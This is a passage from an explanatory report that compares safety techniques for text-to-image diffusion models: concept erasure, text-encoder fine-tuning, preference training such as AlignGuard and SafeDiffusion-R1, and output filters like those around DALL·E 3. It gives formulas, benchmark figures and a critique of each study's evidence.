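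Later researchers tried other targets. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. One alternative trains the model to treat the concept like an empty prompt, so the target in the example would be 0.2. Another uses a broader "anchor" concept, such as "painting" for one painter's style, though this can also affect neighbouring concepts.

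### Calculating the edit directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), developed by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, achieves a similar result without step-by-step training. The text encoder represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In each cross-attention layer, two tables of weights convert these embeddings into signals for the image generator. UCE calculates new tables that convert an unwanted word as if it were a harmless one.

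Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of the original tables, $E$ the set of concepts to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. For each concept $c_i$ in $E$, the developer chooses a replacement $c_i^*$ and calculates the replacement's output, $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$. The new table $W$ should make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\left\|Wc_i-v_i^*\right\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\left\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\right\|^2$$

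The first part measures how far the erased concepts are from their replacements, and the second how much the preserved concepts have changed. Because both are squared errors, ordinary algebra gives the best $W$ in one calculation:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

For an artist's style, the replacement might be "art". For nudity, the researchers used the empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

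UCE is less able to separate two concepts when their embeddings are similar. If an erased word and a preserved word had perpendicular embeddings, the formula could redirect the first and leave the second almost untouched. If their embeddings were identical, it could only send both to a point halfway between the two targets. Unsafe concepts that resemble lawful ones are therefore difficult for UCE to isolate.

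UCE removes less nudity than ESD but changes everyday pictures less. In Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues' test on I2P, it reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD. (ESD had scored 83% on the same prompts in its own paper, which is another reason to compare methods only within a single study.) The researchers measured side effects with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look and is zero for identical ones. Everyday pictures changed by 0.12 after UCE and by 0.23 after ESD. UCE could erase 100 artists' styles at once with little loss of quality, but at 500 its FID rose from about 15 to 72, which means its pictures no longer looked much like real photographs.

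Later methods build on the same idea. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE combines it with small adapters to remove up to 100 concepts, and EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) substitutes one concept for another, as UCE does, but sets many of the edited weights to zero.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, note that erasure by training takes a lot of computation on today's much larger models, and that repeated closed-form edits accumulate and distort the images. Their method, BLOCK, replaces one narrow layer between the text encoder and the image generator with a small network that imitates the old layer but represents concepts as separate features. The developer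 then disables the features for the unwanted concept. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods. This is encouraging for modern models, although the main tests covered styles and objects, not violence or sexual content.

### Retraining the text encoder

A developer can also change what the text encoder passes to the image generator, without changing the generator itself. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that give matching captions and images similar embeddings. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2024) retrained CLIP to treat an unsafe caption like its safe counterpart.

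The Safe-CLIP paper justifies fine-tuning on the grounds that large-scale data cleaning did not yet work well enough. One of its experiments supports this view. It used unsafe captions to search a collection of ordinary and explicit pictures, and measured how often the top result was unsafe. The rate was 57.1% for the original CLIP, 55.6% for a version trained on filtered data, and 8.4% for Safe-CLIP. The filtered version was trained on a different dataset, so this is not a controlled test of filtering, but the benefit of fine-tuning is clear.

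To train Safe-CLIP, the researchers started with captions of everyday photographs and had a language model write an unsafe version of each. They then generated matching unsafe images. This gave them 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, a safe image, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. They gave only verified researchers access to the captions and did not release the unsafe images.

Training has to move the unsafe captions without disturbing the safe ones. Let $T_0$ be the original text encoder, $T$ the new one, $u$ an unsafe caption and $s$ its safe counterpart. Two of the terms in the loss are

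$$-\cos\bigl(T(u),\,T_0(s)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad-\cos\bigl(T(s),\,T_0(s)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Minimizing the first term moves the unsafe caption's embedding to where the original encoder placed the safe caption, and minimizing the second keeps the safe caption's embedding where it was. Other terms align captions with images in the same way, so that an unsafe caption also matches the safe picture. The image generator can use the new encoder without being retrained, because safe captions still produce nearly the same embeddings as before.

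Safe-CLIP reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate of unsafe images from 26.2% to 3.6% on the researchers' own test prompts, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. The researchers' test prompts came from the same language model as their training prompts, which probably explains part of the difference. I2P's prompts are also less explicit. GPT-3.5 rated only 13.9% of them as unsafe text, compared with 79.1% of the researchers' unsafe captions. An encoder that has learned to redirect unsafe language has less to redirect when the prompt looks innocent and the image model adds the unsafe content itself.

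SafeText, from Hu, Jiang and Gong, fine-tunes the encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their old positions, without specifying where they should go. The loss is $L_u-\lambda L_e$, where $L_u$ is the average movement of safe prompts, $L_e$ is the average movement of unsafe ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The researchers measured the movement of unsafe prompts by change in direction and aimed to make each new embedding perpendicular to the old one. They trained on 30,000 safe prompts and 30,000 unsafe ones.

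An experiment supported that choice. Rotating the embeddings of unsafe prompts by a fixed distance removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts from the pictures, while lengthening the embeddings by the same distance without rotating them removed only 35.7%.

SafeText reduced the number of exposed body parts by at least 98.7% on four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, compared with 80% to 87% for ESD. It also changed the pictures for safe prompts much less than the six rival methods, with LPIPS scores of about 0.21 against 0.50 or more. On five other image models, the reduction was at least 90.2%. These are the strongest results of any method in this section, but Hu and colleagues tested only sexual content. They also did not measure whether the picture for an unsafe prompt still showed the harmless parts of the request, which SafeText does not train the encoder to keep. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) takes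 the opposite approach and redirects each unsafe input to the most similar safe example in the dataset, so that the encoder loses less of its general knowledge.

If a safeguard changes only the encoder of an open-weight model, anyone with the weights can undo it by restoring the original CLIP encoder, which is public. Kumar, Joly and colleagues replaced a layer inside the image generator partly for this reason.

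### Broad harms and offensive words

Nudity is fairly easy to target because it has a name and a recognisable appearance, whereas hate, humiliation and crime can look like almost anything. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared a model from which they had erased only "nudity" with one from which they had erased twenty concepts, including violence, weapons, blood and drug use. They used the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet to assess the images.

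| I2P category | Original unsafe rate | "Nudity" erased | Twenty concepts erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 35% | 16% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 16% |
| Hate | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 41% | 16% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 32% | 22% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 24% |

Erasing "nudity" more than halved the rate of unsafe pictures for sexual prompts but reduced it by only about a seventh for violent ones. Meng and colleagues later found a similar pattern with ESD, which lowered the rate from 23% to 10% for sexual prompts but only from 32% to 26% for violent ones. The longer list of harms helped considerably, so a developer can cover more harms by naming them. Even then, these judges rated more than a fifth of the pictures for prompts about violence, self-harm and illegal activity as unsafe.

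Earlier researchers had largely overlooked the harm of offensive text in generated images. Older image models could barely spell, but newer ones can put a legible slur on a sign or a T-shirt. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, built the ToxicBench benchmark to study this problem. It combines 437 offensive words with 218 prompts that ask for a word to appear in the picture. Each offensive word is paired with a harmless one, so testers can check whether a safeguard also damages ordinary text.

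The existing methods did badly. The researchers counted how many characters differed between the requested word and the closest text in the image. Safe-CLIP increased this difference by 2.87 characters for offensive words and 2.65 for harmless ones, so it mostly made the model worse at spelling. ESD does not work with Stable Diffusion 3, which is a flow model, so the researchers could test it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which already rendered text poorly.

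The team's remedy was again to train on pairs. For each offensive prompt, they generated two pictures that were almost identical except for the word. During training, the model received the offensive prompt and a noisy version of the offensive picture, and had to produce the harmless picture. The team trained LoRA adapters only on the few layers that control writing. Training more layers worked much less well and increased the distance for offensive words in Stable Diffusion 3 by only 0.49 characters, compared with 3.63. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned the text encoder in an earlier version of the paper, but the final version reports that changing the image generator consistently worked better.

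In a user study, participants recognised the offensive words in 78.67% of pictures before this training and in 26.56% afterwards. The training used none of the test words, so its effect extended to offensive words the model had not been trained on. But the share of harmless words that people could read also fell, from 83.43% to 55.40%. Losing a third of the readable text would be a serious drawback for anyone who makes posters or packaging.

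Some writing is offensive only in certain contexts. The earlier version of the paper gives the example of "yellow fever", which is a disease on a hospital sign but can become a sexual remark beside pictures of certain people, so no list of words can separate the two uses. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a more serious case of the same problem. Consent is not visible in a picture, so fine-tuning can prevent NCII only by also preventing lawful images, either of nudity in general or of the particular person.

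## The case for RLHF and other preference training

Preference training teaches a model which of several pictures for the same prompt is better. Developers already use it to make chatbots safer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to do the same for image models in *AlignGuard*.

Supporters of preference training point out that harm often depends on context. A picture of a kitchen with knives is safe, but a picture of someone harassing a person with a knife is not, so erasing the concept "knife" would remove too much. Fine-tuning on safe pictures shows the model what to draw, but not what was wrong with the alternative. Preference training can compare two nearly identical pictures of which only one is acceptable, so the harmful detail is the main thing the model can learn from the comparison.

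Preference training can also cover many harms at once, because each pair of pictures defines a harm by example. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that the erasure methods available to them damaged a model when used to remove more than about 100 concepts.

Kumar and colleagues, who developed SafeDiffusion-R1, give another reason to use reinforcement learning in particular. A model changes as it trains, so a fixed set of examples may no longer match its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new pictures, so the feedback always applies to its current output.

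### From comparisons to a reward

In standard RLHF, people look at two pictures for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A reward model $R$ learns to give each picture a score that predicts these choices:

$$P(x^+\succ x^-\mid c)=\sigma\bigl(R(c,x^+)-R(c,x^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x^+$ the preferred picture and $x^-$ the rejected one. If $x^+$ scores 2 and $x^-$ scores 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose $x^+$ 73% of the time.

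The image model then trains to earn a high reward without changing too much:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\bigl[R(c,x)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the model generates picture $x$ from prompt $c$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the original model. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are and is zero when they behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty matters because a reward model only approximates what people want, so training without it could lead to odd pictures that score well but look bad.

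A diffusion model cannot easily calculate the probability of a finished picture. Reinforcement learning methods get around this by treating each denoising step as a decision. The network receives a noisy picture $z_t$ and the prompt, and moves to a slightly cleaner picture $z_{t-1}$. If the software adds a little random noise at each step, the possible next pictures follow a bell curve around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$, with a known spread $\sigma_t$. The probability of each step is then simple to calculate, and the logarithms add up over the whole sequence:

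$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\frac{\|z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}\right]$$

Training can now make the steps that led to a good picture more likely. But the reward comes only after the last step, so it does not show which of perhaps 50 steps made the picture good or bad.

Most reward models for images measure how attractive a picture is and how well it matches its prompt, so they give higher scores to unsafe pictures when the prompt is unsafe. According to Kumar and colleagues, earlier researchers usually avoided this problem by training only on safe prompts or by keeping NSFW pictures out of the reward model's data. With either method, the image model never learns how to handle unsafe prompts. To use preference training as a safeguard, a developer has to change what counts as the better picture.

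### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical property of the objective above, which is that the best possible model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$R(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+b(c)$$

A picture's reward therefore depends on how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original. The term $b(c)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two pictures for the same prompt. Substituting this expression for the reward into the formula for people's choices gives a loss that trains the image model directly on the comparisons.

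For diffusion models, researchers replace the probabilities with noise-prediction errors, because a model is generally more likely to generate the kind of picture it can denoise accurately. Let $\ell_\theta(x,c)$ be the trained model's error on a noisy version of picture $x$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x,c)$ the error of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\Bigl[\bigl(\ell_\theta(x^+,c)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+,c)\bigr)-\bigl(\ell_\theta(x^-,c)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-,c)\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

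The first difference is negative if the model has improved on the preferred picture, and the second is positive if it has become worse at the rejected one. Both changes lower the loss, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to them.

At the start of training the two copies are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the error on the preferred picture then falls from 0.10 to 0.09, while the error on the rejected picture rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the square bracket equals −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03. With $\beta=100$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(3)$, or about 0.05.

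The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the errors had risen to 0.11 and 0.14, the bracket would still be −0.03 and the loss would be just as low, even though the model had become worse at both pictures. A developer who uses DPO for safety therefore has to check that the model can still draw acceptable pictures well.

### AlignGuard's synthetic comparisons

Liu and colleagues created their comparisons without human labellers. They started with 723 harmful concepts in the seven categories that I2P covers. A language model wrote unsafe prompts about these concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part while changing as little else as possible. The image model they wanted to protect generated a picture from each version. The resulting dataset has 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

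Training uses each pair of pictures twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt. Both times, the model learns to prefer the safe picture. Training with the safe prompt helps the model keep following ordinary prompts, and leaving it out raised the unsafe rate on the test prompts from 7% to 16%.

The team also tried to teach the model to refuse, as a chatbot would. The unsafe rate was 21% when the preferred picture was a black image and 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it. The closely matched safe picture worked much better, which fits the argument that a model learns most from small differences. But the paper's main ablations don't include the most direct test of that argument, which would be fine-tuning on the same safe pictures without the rejected ones.

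The labels are also rough, because AlignGuard always marks the picture from the unsafe prompt as the worse one. The classifiers Q16 and NudeNet flagged only about half of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe test prompts, so many of the pictures rejected in training were probably harmless.

A single LoRA adapter trained on all seven categories left unsafe rates between 16% and 22%, depending on the category. Liu and colleagues instead trained a separate adapter for each category, which they call a safety expert, and merged the seven. To merge them, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through every expert and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For each position in the merged adapter, they copied the neuron from the expert whose response was most often the strongest. The merged adapter's unsafe rates were between 4% and 9%.

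The experts also reduced unsafe images in categories they weren't trained on. The one trained on hate reduced the unsafe rate for sexual prompts to 11%, while the one trained on sexual content reduced it only to 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that harmful pictures from different categories share visual features, such as blood, which appears in scenes of both violence and self-harm. If so, a developer may not need training examples of every possible harm.

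The AlignGuard paper compares its method with three earlier ones on its own test prompts and on two human-written prompt sets, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion.

| Unsafe rate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignGuard's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 51% | 36% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% |

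The method also worked on the larger SDXL model, where it lowered the unsafe rate on I2P from 31% to 8%.

Liu and colleagues claim that AlignGuard removes seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods. They base this on the 723 concepts in its training data, but they measured unsafe rates for whole categories, so they did not show that each concept was removed.

The comparison also puts the erasure methods at a disadvantage. ESD and UCE broke down when the team tried to erase all 723 concepts, so it gave them only the seven category names, while AlignGuard learned from thousands of prompts and pictures. The breakdown is good evidence that the erasure methods cannot handle such a long list, but weaker evidence of how they would perform with a well-chosen list of moderate length. In the earlier test of ESD, erasing twenty named concepts worked considerably better than erasing one.

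AlignGuard's unsafe rate was 10% with a tenth of the training data, 17% with half and 7% with all of it, so more data did not steadily lower the rate.

### Subtracting a safety cost

AlignGuard's labels take no account of which picture people would find more attractive. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, combined safety with ordinary human preferences in a single score:

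$$R_\lambda(c,x)=R(c,x)-\lambda\,C(x)$$

The reward $R$ comes from PickScore, a model that predicts which generated images people prefer. The cost $C$ estimates how harmful an image is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost.

In an invented example, an unsafe picture has a reward of 21 and a cost of 12, while a safe alternative has a reward of 20 and a cost of 2. With $\lambda=0.15$, the unsafe picture scores 21 − 1.8 = 19.2 and the safe one scores 20 − 0.3 = 19.7, so the safe picture is preferred. With $\lambda=0.05$, the scores are 20.4 and 19.9, and the unsafe picture is preferred because it matches the prompt better. If $\lambda$ is too small, the training data will therefore include some unsafe pictures labelled as preferred.

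To train the cost model, the researchers collected 15,000 prompts about harmful subjects, generated pictures from them and formed 80,000 pairs. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judged how harmful the pictures were, and the cost model learned to reproduce these judgements. An extra term in its loss kept the costs of harmless pictures close to a common average, because trivial differences between two safe pictures might otherwise have outweighed people's preferences.

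The preference data consisted of 7,000 pairs of pictures for harmful prompts and 3,000 for ordinary ones. For each harmful prompt, SDXL generated an unsafe picture and then edited it to follow a milder version of the prompt. This should keep more of the original scene than generating a second picture. For the ordinary prompts, both pictures were safe, so human preferences mostly decided between them. In each pair, the researchers labelled the picture with the higher combined score as preferred, and they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pairs with DPO. They also added altered copies of any pairs that the model was slow to learn.

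On sexual prompts from I2P, safety-constrained DPO reduced the unsafe rate from 31.9% to 4.4%. RECE, the best erasure method tested, reached 4.7%, and ESD reached 5.1%. AlignGuard reached 10.5%, so the advantage over erasure reported in its own paper did not hold for sexual content in this test.

Preference training had a clearer advantage across all seven categories. It lowered the average unsafe rate from 35.5% to 17.1%, compared with 21.3% for ESD and 24.2% for UCE. Preference training also made pictures for ordinary prompts slightly more appealing. On one set of these prompts, the score from ImageReward, another model of human preferences, rose from 0.16 to 0.28, whereas AlignGuard lowered it to −0.11.

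The result for illegal activity was much worse, with the unsafe rate nearly doubling from 10.2% to 19.8%. Ruan and colleagues think this may be because their dataset contained few examples of illegal activity. But Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD and UCE also raised the rate in this category, by smaller amounts, so a shortage of training examples is probably not the whole explanation.

Another reason to treat the averages with caution is that some of the prompts used to train the cost model came from I2P, which was also the test set. The cost model may therefore be better at recognising harm in pictures from I2P prompts than in pictures from new ones.

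### SafeDiffusion-R1, step by step

AlignGuard and safety-constrained DPO train on fixed pairs of images, but SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) needs only prompts. The model generates its own images during training, and the software scores each one against a safer version of the prompt.

The scoring uses HPSv2, a reward model for human preferences that places text and images in a common space of embeddings. The researchers first encoded five phrases describing safe pictures, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three describing sexual ones. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a safety direction:

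$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

The software then checks whether a prompt's embedding $z_c$ points along this direction or against it. If the product $z_c\cdot v$ is negative, it treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts the embedding towards safety before calculating the reward:

$$z_c'=\frac{z_c+\alpha v}{\|z_c+\alpha v\|},\qquad r(x,c)=z_x\cdot z_c'$$

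Here $z_x$ is the picture's embedding, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls the size of the shift.

A simplified example with two numbers per embedding shows how this changes the reward. The first number represents the general scene and the second represents safety, so $v=(0,1)$. An unsafe prompt has the embedding (0.8, −0.6). One picture has the same embedding, and another, at (1, 0), shows the same scene without the harmful part. With the original prompt, the unsafe picture gets a reward of 1.00 and the harmless one gets 0.80. The shift changes the prompt's embedding to (0.8, −0.1), or about (0.99, −0.12) after rescaling, so the unsafe picture now gets 0.87 and the harmless one gets 0.99.

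This shift affects only the reward. The image model still receives the original prompt, so it learns to respond to unsafe wording with a safer picture of the same scene.

The last part is GRPO, which works on a group of pictures for each prompt, 16 in the main experiments. It compares each picture's reward $r_k$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$ to get an advantage:

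$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s+\delta}$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Suppose four pictures score 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18. The mean is 0.24, so the differences from it are 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. Their squares average 0.002, which makes the standard deviation about 0.0447. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the first two pictures more probable and those that produced the last two less probable.

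Rewards of 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 would give the same advantages. This rescaling is useful because pictures for ordinary prompts typically get rewards of 0.25 to 0.30 in this system, while explicit pictures get less than 0.08 after the shift. Kumar and colleagues argue that without it, unsafe prompts would dominate training and damage the model's other abilities. The drawback of a relative score is that the best picture in a group gets a positive advantage even if all the pictures are unsafe.

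The size of each update depends on the ratio $\rho$ between a denoising step's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, raising the probability of a good step by more than 0.01% brings no further gain. A KL penalty also discourages large changes. The paper describes it as a check on how far the model has moved from its previous version, so many small changes could still take the model a long way from the original.

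The researchers applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. They also tested a simpler reward that only penalised pictures for matching the nudity prompts. It nearly eliminated nudity, but the model began to produce structureless images that matched no prompt. The method is also sensitive to the choice of phrases. With a longer and more varied list, the model's GenEval score fell to 10.8, compared with 42.1 for the original.

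### How SafeDiffusion-R1 compares with erasure

The table below shows I2P results for SafeDiffusion-R1 and several erasure methods. Receler, RECE, AdvUnlearn and SAeUron are more recent than ESD and UCE. The first column of figures counts every body part that NudeNet detected, including feet, bellies and armpits, which the next column leaves out. The last column gives the unsafe rate across all seven categories, according to Q16.

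| Method | All nudity detections | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 31.3% |
| ESD | 121 | 33 | 32.8% |
| Receler | 115 | 40 | 27.0% |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | not reported |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | not reported |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 4 | 18.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 without the safe phrases | 15 | 3 | 33.4% |

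The paper's abstract reports 15 nudity detections and an unsafe rate of 18.07%, but no single model achieved both. The variant with 15 detections had an unsafe rate of 33.4%, slightly worse than ESD's, while the variant with the 18.07% rate had 31 detections. The second variant is the better safeguard, because nearly all of its additional detections were feet, bellies and armpits.

For nudity alone, preference training was no better than the best erasure method, AdvUnlearn, which left only two of the more serious detections. The advantage of SafeDiffusion-R1 is that it works on a wider range of unsafe content. Its unsafe rate was 17.3% for violent prompts and 14.6% for shocking ones, compared with 27.1% and 34.8% for Receler, although Receler did better on harassment and illegal activity.

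This breadth is only partly convincing as evidence of generalisation. Kumar and colleagues present it that way because all their unsafe training prompts were about nudity, but their safe phrases also mention the absence of violence, gore and weapons, so the safety direction already contained some information about other harms. The variant without those phrases had an unsafe rate of 32.0% for violent prompts, which suggests that much of the breadth came from the phrases.

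It is also unclear how much SafeDiffusion-R1 improves on AlignGuard. Kumar and colleagues list an overall unsafe rate of 19.8% for AlignGuard, but their five category rates for it range from 20.7% to 33.3%. An average cannot be lower than all of its inputs, so either the overall figure is wrong or it includes categories missing from the table.

### Whose feedback, and which developers use it

In all three methods, software judges safety. AlignGuard assumes that the picture from the rewritten prompt is safer, safety-constrained DPO relies on GPT-4o, and SafeDiffusion-R1 relies on eight short phrases and an embedding model. The last two also draw indirectly on human preferences through PickScore and HPSv2, which model those preferences, but mainly for how good a picture looks and how well it fits the prompt. The three methods are therefore preference training, but their safety signal is not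 the human feedback used in RLHF. This makes them cheap to run, but errors in the automated judgements carry over into training.

Google reports using human feedback as a safety measure for its image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its measures against risk, along with dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning and filters in the finished product. Two later cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), use the same words. None of the cards defines "critic". It is probably another model that scores outputs, in which case people may supply only a small part of the feedback. The cards also give no rates of unsafe output, and the human ratings they publish are about quality, such as how well the models edit pictures and render text. The cards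 are therefore evidence that Google uses RLHF for safety, but not of how well it works.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filtering the training data and checking prompts, uploads and finished pictures. It does not mention RLHF or any other preference training of the image model, though OpenAI may still use such training.

OpenAI released a newer image model on November 4, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google has replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with a newer model in its Gemini app.

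Alibaba's Qwen team describes only quality rewards for Qwen-Image-2.0. The team already uses GRPO, so it could add safety without a new training method, but it would need a safety reward that it trusted.

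## The case for filters outside the model

People who favour filters outside the model accept that a capable model will always be able to draw things it shouldn't, and think the operator should put most of its effort into checking the model's inputs and outputs.

Whether a picture is harmful often depends on who it shows and why someone wants it. Neither a model nor a filter can determine consent from pixels, but a website's operator can also check whether the user uploaded a photograph of a person, what they asked for, and what else they have done with the account. The operator can then block sexualised edits of any uploaded photograph while still letting people generate invented characters in swimsuits.

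Operators can also change a filter quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the written policy behind them, so a new policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, is a model that receives the policy with each item and works out whether the item breaks it, so staff can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI uses the tool on its image generator. The company typically launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product.

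This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this reasoning. The company combines filters with training its models to respond safely, an approach it calls "defense in depth".

### What removing data cannot guarantee

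In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the most careful argument against relying on the weights. Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a model. Researchers now also use the term for suppressing certain content in a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that these are different goals, and that achieving the first does not achieve the second.

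A trained model's weights mix together what it learned from all its training pictures, so a developer can't delete one picture's influence from the model as they can delete the picture from a dataset. The most thorough way to remove that influence is to delete the picture from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Even then, the new model may learn the same thing from patterns spread across many other pictures.

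A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain the model, and it might still draw something that looks like him. People value generative models because they can produce things that weren't in their training data, and the same ability lets them produce some of what a developer took out.

This is a strong argument against guarantees, but we can infer little from it about how often a model will produce the unwanted picture. GLIDE, trained without any pictures of people, could not draw a person when asked. Filtering the data can help a lot in reducing unsafe pictures, even if a developer can't promise that there will be none.

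Bogen and colleagues don't promise that output filters will work either. They expect filters to miss things, and they point out that a picture that is harmless in itself can do harm depending on how someone uses it. They also think that removing illegal material such as CSAM from training data may be necessary, though not sufficient. Their argument is therefore a good reason to check outputs, but not to stop filtering the data.

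### The layers around DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes in unusual detail how such filters work. Users normally wrote to ChatGPT, which turned their request into a longer prompt for the image model. OpenAI added five layers of protection to this process.

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refusals | ChatGPT declined to write prompts on some sensitive subjects |
| Prompt classifiers | Software checked the user's messages and refused requests that broke the rules |
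| Blocklists | Lists of terms, based partly on experience with DALL·E 2, blocked certain requests |
| Prompt rewriting | ChatGPT changed the request to fit the rules, for example by removing a public figure's name |
| Output classifiers | Software checked the finished picture and could withhold it |

The first four layers work on text, which doesn't reliably predict what the image will show. OpenAI's testers found that harmless prompts could produce images that broke the rules. In a trial of more than 100,000 requests, an early version also occasionally generated public figures the requests hadn't named. A prompt filter cannot catch that, so OpenAI added an output classifier for public figures, along with more refusals and a longer blocklist.

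OpenAI needed several attempts to build the output classifier for sexual content. A frozen CLIP encoder turned each picture into numbers, and a small network turned those numbers into a score. OpenAI first labelled the training pictures by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts. This produced many wrong labels, because an unsafe prompt often gives a safe picture. (AlignGuard's training data has the same weakness.) The team then relabelled the pictures with a Microsoft image-moderation service and checked 1,024 of them by hand to decide what score should count as unsafe.

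The classifier still tended to miss pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI therefore took harmless pictures and pasted a sexual picture over a fifth of each one. It also made copies with a harmless picture pasted in the same place, so that the classifier could not succeed just by detecting the pasting. The final version scored three overlapping parts of each finished picture and used the highest score.

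With these changes, the classifier caught 50 of 64 especially difficult unsafe pictures (78.1%), up from one (1.6%). Its false-positive rate on a more general test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, which is still high for a service that mostly handles harmless requests.

When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again instead of refusing, using the classifier to steer the denoising away from sexual content. In a set of innocent prompts chosen because they tended to produce suggestive pictures, only 0.7% still did so after this change. This let OpenAI help ordinary users without retraining the model, whose training data it had filtered less broadly than DALL·E 2's.

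### OpenAI's current filters

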